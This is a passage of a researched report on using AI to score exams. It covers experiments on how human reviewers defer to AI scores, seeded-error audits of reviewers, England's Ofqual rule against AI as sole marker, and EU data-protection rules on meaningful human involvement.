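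New Jersey's exit exam still counts toward graduation, so the stakes are higher than in Massachusetts, though students who fail can retake it, use an approved alternative test or submit a portfolio. The state also gives some of them an automatic second reading, which partly meets Beatty's request. According to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, another human scorer reviews the writing if the student got the lowest possible score on both parts of the writing rubric and is within two points of the pass mark of 450.

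These conditions exclude most students whom a badly wrong score would cause to fail. Suppose the engine wrongly gives a student the lowest writing scores, which lowers their result by 12 points on the reporting scale. A student who deserved 460 would get 448 and a human review, but one who deserved 455 would get 443 and no review. The error would turn any deserved score from 450 to 461 into a fail, but only two of those 12 scores would lead to a second reading. Reviewing the lowest writing scores of everyone who failed would include the students this rule misses, though it would mean reading more essays.

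New Jersey released the exit exam results on August 17, 2026, and the results of the other new English and mathematics tests on September 18, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *Spring 2026 NJGPA-A and NJSLA-A Results and Score Reports* (2026). The FAQ does not give the share of essays that people read. Its list of what families can see in the online portal includes results, performance levels and a glossary, but not the student's essay. Parents who suspect a mistake may therefore have only the score as evidence.

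## Experiments on people who review AI suggestions

Massachusetts and New Jersey have people read only some of the essays. A programme could instead show a marker the machine's score for every essay and ask the marker to approve or correct it. A researcher quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) says the human contribution to such AI-assisted decisions "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". A few experiments have now tested whether the person adds anything, some with teachers and others with people who do similar checking in other fields.

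### Teachers who saw a wrong grade first

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest of the experiments on markers, in which 1,339 working teachers in Greece each graded one piece of student work. Each teacher first saw five answers, a list of which were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four right answers and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right answer and deserved a 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the 5, and the rest read that an AI system had.

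The researchers measured the distance between each teacher's grade and the deserved one. A teacher who kept the 5 was three points out.

| Version | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (deserved 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (deserved 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance in the harsh version by 0.30 points, or 22% (p = 0.003). It made no significant difference in the lenient version, but that result is less firm because the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41. In an analysis of both versions together, the label's effect did differ between them.

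An effect of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale is modest. The more worrying result is that teachers stayed far from the deserved grade under either label, even though the list practically gave them the answer. On average they corrected about half of the error when the suggested grade was too harsh and a little over a third when it was too lenient. This looks like *anchoring*, in which the number people see first pulls their final judgement toward it. But no group graded the work without a suggestion, so some of the distance may have another cause, such as teachers giving credit for effort.

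The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and little or no effect on the others, though Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons. They suggest that teachers left the harsh grade unchanged because they considered the AI competent. This explanation has weaker support than the main result, because the teachers answered the questions about competence after grading and, on average, rated the AI as less able than the human colleague.

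The direction of the error matters because AI markers tend to score strong essays too low and weaker ones too high. According to the University of Cambridge, several AI systems scored university essays that deserved 75 out of 100 a few points too low, and essays that deserved 50 a few points too high. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same pattern on ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, where essays are scored from 0 to 1,000. The AI models' scores averaged 62 points too high on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 too low on the strongest. If reviewers are more willing to accept AI scores that are too low, the best candidates could lose the most marks. Some systems are too generous overall. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent scored handwritten university exams 0.68 marks too high on average, although its scores had a correlation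 of 0.97 with the human marker's.

### Markers who scored with AI help

The Greek teachers only ever saw wrong suggestions, so their experiment could not show any benefit from AI. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) describes an experiment that could. Ten trainee teachers who had never graded and five experienced teachers scored 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. They first scored every essay alone. Then they saw the AI's score, its confidence and its explanation, and could change their own score. The researchers compared the results with scores that experienced teachers had given the essays earlier:

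| Who scored | Kappa, alone | Kappa, after seeing the AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| The AI | 0.73 | |

The trainees improved significantly but still did worse than the AI, so they would have scored the essays better by copying it. The experienced teachers did better than both the AI and their own first attempt, which is the aim of human review, but there were only five of them, so the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Nobody rescored the essays without AI help, so reconsideration alone may account for part of both gains. The experiment also did not examine what happened when the AI was badly wrong. The teachers reported in a questionnaire that the AI saved them time, although in this experiment they had scored every essay unaided before seeing the AI's suggestions.

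*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in an economics course at an American university, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The teaching assistants marked the first assignment with AI suggestions for a random half of the students, then swapped the two halves for the second assignment. The AI judged whether each essay met each of about 35 rubric items, highlighted the relevant sentences and drafted comments. It left the boxes for the final score and comments empty, so the teaching assistants had to fill them in.

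With AI help, the assistants gave more feedback and their scores varied less from one assistant to another. The students' revised essays scored about five percentage points higher, but the same kind of AI scorer produced those scores. On a later test, which people graded without knowing who had received which feedback, the two groups did about equally well. The assistants spent about as long on an essay with the AI as without it.

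The assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's judgements and reversed 11.3%. An expert separately checked 60 essays and agreed with the AI on 84.6% of the rubric items. If that rate held for all the essays, the AI made about 154 errors in every 1,000 judgements. The assistants changed 113 in every 1,000, so even if every change was right, more than a quarter of the errors remained. The greater consistency of the assistants' scores doesn't show that the scores were accurate, because they all had the same AI's suggestions.

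On first drafts, the assistants reversed an average of 4.7 AI judgements per essay in the first assignment and 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, which they say made the AI more accurate. Growing complacency among the assistants would have produced the same drop, and only separate checks of the AI's accuracy on each assignment could distinguish between the two explanations.

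The assistants preferred an AI that was too strict, because they found it easier to check a fault the AI had reported than to notice one it had missed. This seems to contradict the Greek result. The form of the suggestion may explain the difference, since a comment such as "This essay does not mention substitutes" gives the marker something specific to look for and a low total does not.

### The teaching portfolios

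Final-year student teachers at an Australian university submit a portfolio of lesson plans, pupils' work and reflections to show that they are ready to teach. In *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026), six assessors each marked one portfolio without AI and then another with a tool based on GPT-4. Average marking time fell from 79 minutes to about 13. The tool quoted passages from the portfolio, drafted feedback and suggested scores. The researchers asked the assessors to form their own judgement before looking at its output and to check its claims against the portfolio. The feedback covered an average of 6.8 of the seven teaching standards with the tool, up from 5.3 without it.

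The design could not detect over-reliance, because the researchers planted no errors and the portfolios had no agreed correct result to compare with the assessors' decisions. The AI's feedback and the assessors' reached similar conclusions in 52% of comparisons and different ones in 15%, but these figures do not show who was right, or whether the assessors agreed because they had deferred to the AI. The time saving is also uncertain, because everyone marked the literacy portfolio first and the mathematics portfolio second. Ersozlu and colleagues acknowledge that practice or an easier portfolio may explain some of it.

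The assessors said they saved time on writing, not on scrutiny. But assessors at this university normally spend three to four hours on a portfolio, and thirteen minutes is little time to read one, reach an independent judgement and then check the AI's evidence. A saving this large is a good reason to test whether people still catch mistakes.

### How review becomes a rubber stamp

Careful reviewers can be swayed by a wrong AI score for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose an essay deserves a 4 and the machine gives it a 2. A marker who sees the essay's merits but approves the 2 because they trust the machine more than their own judgment shows automation bias. A marker who starts from the 2, moves up for each merit and stops at 3 is anchored, and might have done the same with a colleague's 2. The Greek experiment partly separates these effects. The difference in results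 between the two labels measures the extra trust in AI, since anchoring would affect both groups.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in pathology in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%.

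To measure anchoring, researchers can use the *weight of advice*:

$$W = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here I is the person's initial judgement, A is the advice and F is the final judgement. If a marker working alone would give an essay a 3, the AI gives it a 5 and the marker settles on a 4, W is (4 − 3)/(5 − 3), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the marker ignored the AI, and 1 means the marker adopted its score. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own.

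The weight measures how much the AI influenced the marker, not whether that influence was harmful. The AI's suggestion made the marker's score a point less accurate if the essay deserved a 3, but the marker should have moved further if it deserved a 5. Meeting halfway is sensible when two equally good judges make independent errors. The weight is also a crude measure for a single essay. If the marker's score and the AI's are one point apart, a marker who can only give whole points must either stay or switch, so W is usually 0 or 1. If the two scores are the same, the formula divides by zero. A programme would need to average over many essays, and it would need the marker's unaided scores to calculate W at all.

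The pathology result applies fairly well to marking, because in both jobs experts put a number on something they can examine themselves. The size of the effect may differ, because markers have a rubric and sample answers to refer to, but an essay takes longer to recheck than an image. The experiment also had no second unaided round, so some experts may have changed their estimates for reasons unrelated to the AI.

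Time pressure is a separate cause. The pathologists judged half of the images under a time limit. They did not abandon right answers more often under the limit, but they relied more on the AI, and when they did abandon a right answer, their errors were larger. AI help also offset some of the damage from hurrying. A marking programme with tight quotas could therefore get better scores on average with AI help than without it, but still get worse mistakes when the AI is wrong.

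Disagreeing can also take more effort than agreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) with 2,784 online workers, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half of the workers only had to reject a wrong figure, while the others also had to type in the right one. The second group missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was no lower.

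The effect of effort is probably the finding from this experiment that applies best to marking. Markers face the same imbalance if they can confirm a score with one click but must write a reason to change it. The exact rates apply less well, because the workers were not trained markers and four of the last seven suggestions were wrong, far more than an exam board would tolerate. If only 5% of scores were wrong, discouraging changes might improve overall accuracy, because most changes would be to scores that were already right, but candidates with wrong scores would be less likely to have them corrected.

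Loss of skill is the hardest cause to study. A marker who rarely scores unaided gets less practice applying the rubric, and so has less basis for overruling the machine. None of these experiments lasted long enough to observe this, but there are some indirect signs. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, which suggests that beginners who always have AI help may never acquire that independence. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people who returned to working alone after AI help felt less motivated and more bored. The economics assistants who first marked with AI did not keep using its feedback techniques when they had to write every comment themselves, mostly for lack of time. A programme could check for a decline in skill by regularly having its reviewers score some essays without AI and comparing their scores with an expert panel's.

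### Acceptance rates and seeded errors

The easiest statistic to collect about reviewers is how often they accept the machine's score, and it says very little. If 50 of 1,000 machine scores are wrong and the reviewer corrects 10 of them, the reviewer has accepted 99% of the scores and 80% of the errors survive. The same 99% could describe excellent work or useless work:

| Wrong machine scores per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Right scores changed | Acceptance rate | Wrong scores afterwards |
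|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 99% | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

The relationship is

$$\text{acceptance rate} = 1 - ec - (1-e)f$$

where e is the share of machine scores that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of right scores that the reviewer changes. One known number cannot determine three unknown ones. A very accurate engine will produce a high acceptance rate even with a perfect reviewer, and a reviewer who never looks at the essays will always accept 100%.

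Seeded errors measure the catch rate, c, directly. The programme takes essays whose scores experts have already agreed on, attaches wrong machine scores to them and mixes them into the reviewer's normal work. It also includes some agreed essays with the right machine score, to measure f. None of these scores count toward a result. If the reviewer corrects 10 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 20%. If the same reviewer also made 10 justified corrections to real scores, the real work probably contained about 10/0.2, or 50, errors, with 40 still uncorrected. With only 50 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, so the real work could have contained about 30 to 90 errors.

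Markers may miss a machine's scoring error because of automation bias or because the essay is hard to score. To separate these causes, a second group of markers should score the same essays without seeing any machine score. If 70% of them give the right score, compared with 40% of those who saw a wrong machine score, the machine's score lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. Ordinary difficulty accounts for the other 30 points of error.

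The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. Beck's workers caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had misspelled a number, about 77% of those in which it had taken a figure from the wrong year or category, and just 31% of those they could see only by understanding a reporting rule. A marking programme that seeds only obvious faults, such as a 0 for a full page of good writing, would overestimate how well its reviewers catch a misjudged argument. The seeded errors should include both harsh and lenient scores, vary in size, and be few enough that reviewers do not become unusually alert.

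### Testing the remedies

The most common proposal is to have people score before they see the AI's answer. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) recommends holding back the AI's decision until the end. Both groups of markers in the Chinese essay experiment worked in this order and improved, and the economics assistants said they made up their own minds first. But no experiment with markers has directly compared the two orders. Scoring first also does not fully protect people, since the pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and some still changed right answers to wrong ones.

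One certain benefit of saving the marker's first score before revealing the machine's is that anyone can later see how far the marker moved and in which direction. An instruction to think first, like the one given to the Australian assessors, leaves no such record. Scoring first also requires the marker to read every essay in full, so most of the possible time saving is lost. Texas keeps the machine's score hidden from its human scorers throughout, which removes its influence entirely but also any help it could have given.

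There is little evidence on the effects of AI explanations. The experienced teachers in the Chinese experiment rated the AI's explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, but every marker received them, so nobody knows whether they improved the scores. Such ratings can be misleading, since in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, the participants who made more errors by following a biased AI also tended to find it more helpful. The Australian assessors noticed that a fluent draft could hide weak evidence. Highlighting the sentences behind a judgement, as the economics tool did, seems safer than giving a persuasive paragraph because it directs the marker back to the essay.

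A trial registered by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, should give a better answer. It assigns teachers to see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with a short reason, and deliberately makes some of the AI grades wrong. The researchers hoped to include 1,500 teachers. The October 2025 registry entry contains no results.

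Some forms of training help. In the study of warnings, 93% of the people told about the risk of AI error later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, and the warning reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. However, noticing that an AI makes mistakes is easier than finding a particular one. Duolingo's proctors rejected more false warnings after the company told them to look for independent evidence, which suggests that specific instructions help more than a general caution. Seeing the AI fail did not help in Beck and colleagues' study, where workers whose first three suggestions were all wrong caught no more of the later errors than workers whose first three were all right.

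Professional expertise and familiarity with technology are poor substitutes for such training. DHInsights reports on experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well a treatment would work for them. Although doctors saw results that contradicted the AI, they were no better than lay people at recognising its mistake. In Greece, the teachers most confident with technology were among those who deferred to the harsh AI grade. Scepticism may be more useful. Workers in Beck's study who had expressed doubts about AI a week before the task caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more figures that were right.

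Accountability can help or backfire, depending on what the programme holds people accountable for. The Australian researchers asked assessors to explain their reasoning when they disagreed with the AI. That leaves a useful record, but Beck's results suggest that it also discourages disagreement. A fairer rule would require a short reason for every score, including those that match the AI's, or at least make the marker type the score into an empty box. In Beck's experiment, half of the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but this made no difference. A larger reward, or the prospect of losing marking work, might have more effect. Judging reviewers by the seeded errors they catch would reward careful review more directly than judging them by speed or agreement.

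No experiment has yet varied the number of AI-scored essays that a marker reviews in a day. The pathology results support limits on time pressure, and slower workers in Beck's study missed fewer errors after adjustment for their other characteristics. But they also changed more right answers, and more time does not guarantee more scrutiny. A programme with a fixed number of readers could give them fewer essays and more time for each. The study of Claude Code suggests choosing papers near a grade boundary, where a small error can change the result.

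Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, question whether people should review AI suggestions at all. In their experiment with professional radiologists, AI predictions did not improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight (the reverse of automation bias) and treated them as independent of their own readings. A marker could likewise treat an engine's score as independent evidence when the essay's length has raised both scores. The researchers conclude that, unless people can overcome these errors, it is usually better to give each case either to a person or to the AI.

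For exams, that would mean a form of routing, in which nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. One argument for having humans do some of the work is also weaker in marking than in medicine. The radiologists improved when they received background information about the patient, which the AI lacked. Exam markers normally get no information about the candidate, because it could bias them, so they and the AI judge the same page.

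## England's rule against AI as the sole marker

England's exam regulator, Ofqual (the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation), does not allow AI to be the sole marker of a student's work. This rules out giving each student's work either to a person or to the AI, as the radiology researchers would usually do with cases.

Ofqual regulates the awarding organisations that mark exams, including the four exam boards that can offer GCSEs. These organisations awarded just under 12 million regulated qualifications in 2025, according to the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). An organisation that breaks Ofqual's conditions can be fined or, in the worst case, lose its official recognition.

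### How Ofqual reaches the rule

Ofqual's conditions define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using set criteria to judge the level a student has reached. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* (2023), a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, explains that AI cannot be the only assessor because it is not a person who can make such judgements. Gateway Qualifications also applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves, so a tutor cannot leave the marking of a portfolio to a chatbot.

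Ofqual told all awarding organisations about the rule in September 2023. In its policy paper the following April, Ofqual (2024) added a precautionary reason. AI marking might be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain, and Ofqual wanted more evidence before trusting AI alone with decisions this important. Better evidence could remove this second reason, but even a perfectly accurate AI would not be a person, so Ofqual would presumably still have to change its conditions to let AI mark alone.

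Taken literally, the definition would also forbid a scanner to mark multiple-choice answers. Ofqual avoids this by not counting such systems as AI, provided that human experts clearly set the marking rules and the system cannot go beyond them. The reasoning becomes clearer in a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026. Joanna Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, points out that experts have already used their judgement when they write a multiple-choice question and its key. Matching an answer to the key requires no more of it. (A different researcher, David Williamson, co-wrote the 2012 framework for automated scoring.)

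Human judgement enters other systems less directly:

| System | Where human judgement enters | Can experts trace how it produced a mark? | Same answer, same mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Experts write the rules | Yes | Yes |
| Engine with chosen text features | Choice of features, human-marked training answers | Yes | Yes |
| Language model trained further on marked answers | Human-marked training answers | No | Not always |
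| General language model given a mark scheme | Mark scheme and instructions | No | Not always |

The second row does not fit clearly on either side of Ofqual's distinction. An engine like e-rater stays fixed after training, but its weights come from data, not from rules written by experts. The most natural reading is that it counts as AI, because the exception is for marking rules that people set.

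### What changed in July 2026

On July 16, 2026, Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy paper with a new version. The clearest change is its stated purpose. The old introduction focused on the questions generative AI had raised in 2023, but the new one also presents responsible use of AI as a way to improve efficiency and promote growth. The Secretary of State for Business and Trade joined the two ministers who had requested the original. Ofqual's five objectives stayed the same: fairness for students, valid qualifications, security, public confidence and innovation.

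Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker appears to have survived its policy update. *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association for teachers of the deaf, apparently repeats Ofqual's announcement, including the statement that "our regulatory approach remains the same". *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment*, by RM, a company that sells exam software, also notes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow. The update therefore looks like a change of emphasis, with more encouragement for AI in other roles.

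### The jobs AI could do

Williamson considers AI as the primary marker only hypothetically, because the current rules don't allow it. AI could also act as a second marker, check the quality of human marking, pick out unusual answers, or help train examiners. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), a blog post about the working paper, calls quality checks and marker training promising but describes AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

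Using AI for quality checks is attractive because most marks in England come from one person. A second person usually looks at an answer only if the exam board selects it for a check or there is an enquiry after the results. Suppose examiners have marked 100,000 answers, 5,000 of them badly, and have time to reread 10,000. A random selection would include about 500 of the badly marked answers. If an AI picked 10,000 answers that included 60% of the badly marked ones, the examiners would reread 3,000 badly marked answers. The other 2,000 bad marks would stand, but most of them would also have stood with random selection.

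In this arrangement, a false alarm takes up an examiner's time but should not harm the student, as long as the examiner does not defer to the AI. The checks could still be unfair if the AI was better at spotting harsh marks for some groups of students than for others. Williamson therefore wants exam boards to monitor whether disagreements between human and AI affect some groups more than others.

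In training, frequent disagreement with the AI could show that an examiner needs more practice with the mark scheme. An AI mistake at this stage would not directly change any student's mark, but examiners who learned to match the AI would become less useful as an independent check on it.

### Why agreement with human marks is not enough

An engine can agree closely with examiners while doing something quite different from what they do. Williamson mentions the possibility that an AI bases its mark only on the first half of an answer. That would break Ofqual's requirement to take all admissible evidence into account, yet the statistics might look excellent. If both halves count equally and their quality varies equally, the correlation between the first half's mark and the total is

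$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two halves. Students who start well usually finish well, so ρ might be 0.8. An engine that marked the first half perfectly and ignored the rest would then have a correlation of 0.95 with perfect marks for the whole answer. Students who started badly and recovered would lose marks they had earned.

What an exam board has to prove also depends on what it wants the engine to do. The working paper distinguishes four aims: predicting human marks, adding something that human markers lack, copying human markers along with their flaws, and marking better than they do. Agreement with human marks is enough evidence only for the first. It can't show that an engine marks better than people, because an engine that corrected their mistakes would agree with them less.

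Disagreements need interpretation too, because some of the gap between an engine and examiners may be systematic, as with e-rater and GRE essays from mainland China, whereas two examiners often differ because of an individual quirk. Williamson cites a 2024 study by Johnson and Zhang in which GPT-4o was better at predicting an essay writer's ethnicity than the essay's score. That does not prove that ethnicity influenced the scores, but the researchers also found differences between groups that they could not fully explain.

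Exam boards in England also write new questions for each session and almost never pretest them, so there are usually no marked answers for training or testing an engine in advance. A general language model needs no such training, but one group of researchers cited in the working paper recommends checking even a well-tested system on every new exam. People would then have to mark part of each exam before the AI could start, which would reduce the time saved.

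Students also write most of their answers by hand. Software that turns handwriting into text may silently correct a misspelling or replace an unusual word with a common one, and the engine would then mark something the student did not write. This problem will not disappear soon, because Ofqual has proposed allowing on-screen GCSEs and A levels only in subjects with relatively few entries.

Some of the paper's evidence is dated, because several of the studies tested BERT, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and newer models are much more capable. The lack of pretesting and the difficulty of tracing a mark remain problems even with a better model. Williamson also argues that AI cannot exercise academic judgement at all, because such judgement means thinking about another person's thinking. This is mainly a claim about what judgement is, so a marking trial could not settle it.

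### How much human involvement is enough

Ofqual has not decided what type and degree of human involvement is enough for accountability. Williamson writes that this "remains a key regulatory question". It is also unclear whether experts who only monitor statistics, as Duolingo's do every week, would count as human reviewers.

Each option in the working paper has a drawback. If a person reviews every AI mark, the exam board saves little or no work, and the AI's mark may anchor the reviewer's judgement. If the person marks separately, the AI cannot influence them, but somebody has to decide what happens when the marks differ. If people mark only the answers that the AI finds difficult, students may in effect face different standards depending on who or what marked their answers.

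If a sample check finds a mistake and the exam board knows the cause, it can look for other affected answers, as Cognia did in Massachusetts. Williamson asks whether people would have to mark every answer again if nobody could explain why the AI gave the wrong mark. To do that, an exam board with a few weeks to produce its results would need enough examiners on standby.

### Five arrangements under the rule

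Ofqual's published statements settle some arrangements better than others. In the table, "interpretation" means a conclusion that Ofqual has not confirmed.

| Arrangement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags doubtful human marks for a person to check | Allowed | Ofqual explicitly supports AI for quality checks |
| AI and a person mark separately, and the person's mark stands | Allowed | The AI only checks a human mark |
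| AI and a person mark separately, and the exam board averages the marks | Uncertain | Interpretation: AI is not the sole marker, but nobody has judged that the answer deserves the average |
| AI marks and a person confirms | Uncertain | Interpretation: allowed only if the person really judges the answer |
| AI marks and a person reads a sample | Forbidden for answers outside the sample | Interpretation: AI alone determines those marks |

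The rule is hardest to apply when a person confirms a mark suggested by AI. The person's involvement means that AI is nominally not the sole marker, but Williamson cites a legal argument that AI is still the decision-maker if the person approves its decision without scrutiny. The teachers in Greece who kept much of a wrong suggested grade show how easily that could happen. UK data-protection law has its own test of meaningful human involvement, but meeting it would not automatically satisfy Ofqual.

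The 2024 policy excludes AI as the "sole marker", but Williamson writes at one point in the working paper that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. If AI gives the first mark and a person usually accepts it, AI could reasonably be called the primary marker. But a working paper cannot change the conditions, so an exam board that wanted to use this arrangement would need a clear answer from Ofqual on whether it complies.

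The case against sampling is much stronger, because if people read 10% of the answers, the other 90% have no human assessor. The same objection would apply to Cambridge's hybrid marking if an exam board used it for a GCSE, since the marks the engine gives with high confidence are normally final without human review.

Ofqual's wording leaves room for doubt about whether AI alone may mark part of a paper. Ofqual refers in some places to AI as the sole marker of students' "work" and in others to AI as the sole means of determining a student's "mark". Suppose AI alone marks one six-mark answer on an 80-mark paper and people mark the rest. AI has not determined the student's total by itself, but no person has judged that answer. The definition of an assessor suggests that this is not allowed either.

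### Trust, expertise and appeals

Ian Bauckham (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, argues in *Ofqual boss* that accuracy is not enough. He describes exams as part of a social contract in which students accept standardised tests because they expect the results to have value. They also expect trained examiners to mark their work. Even a technically perfect system would break this contract if people did not understand the system or know who was responsible for its mistakes.

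Bauckham has the 2020 grades in mind when he considers public confidence. He told the House of Commons Education Committee that the original grades, issued after the government cancelled exams, were too far removed from individual students' performance for the public to accept. The comparison with AI marking is limited, because an AI engine would at least assess what each student wrote, but the episode shows that a regulator can lose public support for a method very quickly.

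The public may also be right to worry more about bias than about ordinary inconsistency, because random errors partly cancel out over many answers while bias adds up. An engine can therefore look fairer than human markers on each answer but be less fair on the whole exam. Suppose human marks on a long answer are typically wrong by three marks in either direction. An engine's random error is only 1.5 marks, but it also marks every student in a particular group one mark too low. For that group, the engine's typical error on one answer is √(1.5² + 1²), or 1.8 marks, which is still smaller than the human error. Over ten answers, if the random errors are independent, the typical error in the total for a student in that group is 11.1 marks with the engine and 9.5 with human marking.

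Many examiners are working teachers who take what they learn from marking back to their classrooms. Williamson warns that replacing them with AI could reduce assessment expertise in schools. That is a good reason to keep substantial human marking, but not to require a person to mark every answer.

Students can challenge their marks, and Bauckham argues that this becomes harder if nobody can explain how the AI reached them. A language model can write a reason for its mark, but that reason may not describe how it produced the mark. Bauckham's objection is weaker if a trained examiner can mark the answer afresh. The definition of an assessor also covers reviews of marking, so a person would have to take part in the review. However, as Texas shows, a right to human review helps only the students for whom somebody requests it.

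### The case against the rule

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that human markers get tired, apply standards inconsistently and may become stricter or more lenient over time. The association, whose members include technology companies and awarding organisations, thinks the right question is whether AI can improve the whole marking process, but it still regards human oversight as fundamental. According to the working paper, the most common reason for using AI in marking is efficiency, including lower costs, faster marking and a need for fewer examiners. Exam boards already consider it impractical to have two people mark every paper.

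Critics also call the demand for transparency a double standard, because people can't fully explain their own decisions either. Williamson cites the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's reply that institutions make up for the weaknesses of individual judgement. An exam board trains examiners, standardises their marking and monitors the results, so it does not rely on an examiner's self-knowledge, just as a court does not rely on a judge's. This is a strong argument against treating an engine like a lone examiner. But an exam board could put an engine through many of the same checks, so the argument does not show that AI must always be kept out of the final decision.

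The critics' case is strongest for questions with short, predictable answers. Williamson cites a study in which GPT-4 marked short answers about as well as expert human markers, though the study recommended it only for low-stakes tests. If an AI system proved more accurate than a single examiner on such questions, with no bias against any group, the rule would protect trust but result in some wrong marks that AI could have avoided. Ofqual could reduce these errors by allowing AI to mark such questions and keeping people for longer answers, but it would first have to decide whether its definition of an assessor permits this.

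Assessment researchers disagree about how explainable automated scoring must be. Some would accept an engine that is only partly explainable if it is at least as accurate as people. Others want trained human markers to stay involved, because people understand what they read, unless there is broad evidence for using automated scoring alone. In 2024, researchers who examined GPT-4's scores on a high-stakes writing test found the evidence too weak to report those scores without support from e-rater or human markers.

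### Exam boards and trials

Much less is public about what English exam boards think or have tried. Ofqual consulted awarding organisations for the working paper, but the paper does not set out each board's position. Gateway Qualifications, a smaller awarding body, explains the rule to its centres and applies it to them, but does not argue for or against it.

Published trials of AI marking by English exam boards from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. RM reports "proof-of-concept work" with existing customers but gives neither names nor results. The e-Assessment Association describes a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers and sent answers to people when its confidence was low. The association does not name the organisation or the country. The 91% figure means little unless we know how many marks each question carried and how often two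 people agreed, because that level of agreement is much harder to reach on 20-mark essays than on one-mark questions.

Exam boards could trial AI marking without breaking the rule. An AI could mark scanned GCSE answers in parallel with examiners who never see its marks, while the examiners' marks remain the official scores. Senior examiners could then mark a random sample, plus the answers with the largest disagreements, without knowing which mark came from the AI. The random sample would show how often the AI and the original examiners were each wrong, including when both gave the same wrong mark. Publishing the results separately for each type of question and group of students would give Ofqual the context-specific evidence it says is missing.

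## European and UK law on meaningful human involvement

Ofqual's rule requires a person to have marked the work, but it protects only people who take the qualifications Ofqual regulates. Data-protection law covers many more tests, and what matters under it is whether a person had real influence over a decision with serious effects. The EU's AI Act regulates the scoring software itself, even if a person always makes the final decision.

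### Solely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks this into three conditions, all of which must be met: there is a decision about an individual, automated processing alone produced it, and its effects are serious enough.

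An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under guidelines that the EU's data regulators finalised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if somebody just approves whatever the computer recommends. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for the same things in April 2023, in a case about drivers Uber had blocked for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had been involved, but the court found no proof that their role was much more than symbolic.

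A larger case against Uber was simpler. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch data regulator acted on complaints from 171 French drivers and examined the company's practices from 2018 to 2022. Software had suspended or removed drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that no person reviewed these decisions. Uber has appealed. The fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be very expensive, but the case gives little guidance on an examiner who glances at an essay before confirming the machine's score.

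### When a score counts as the decision

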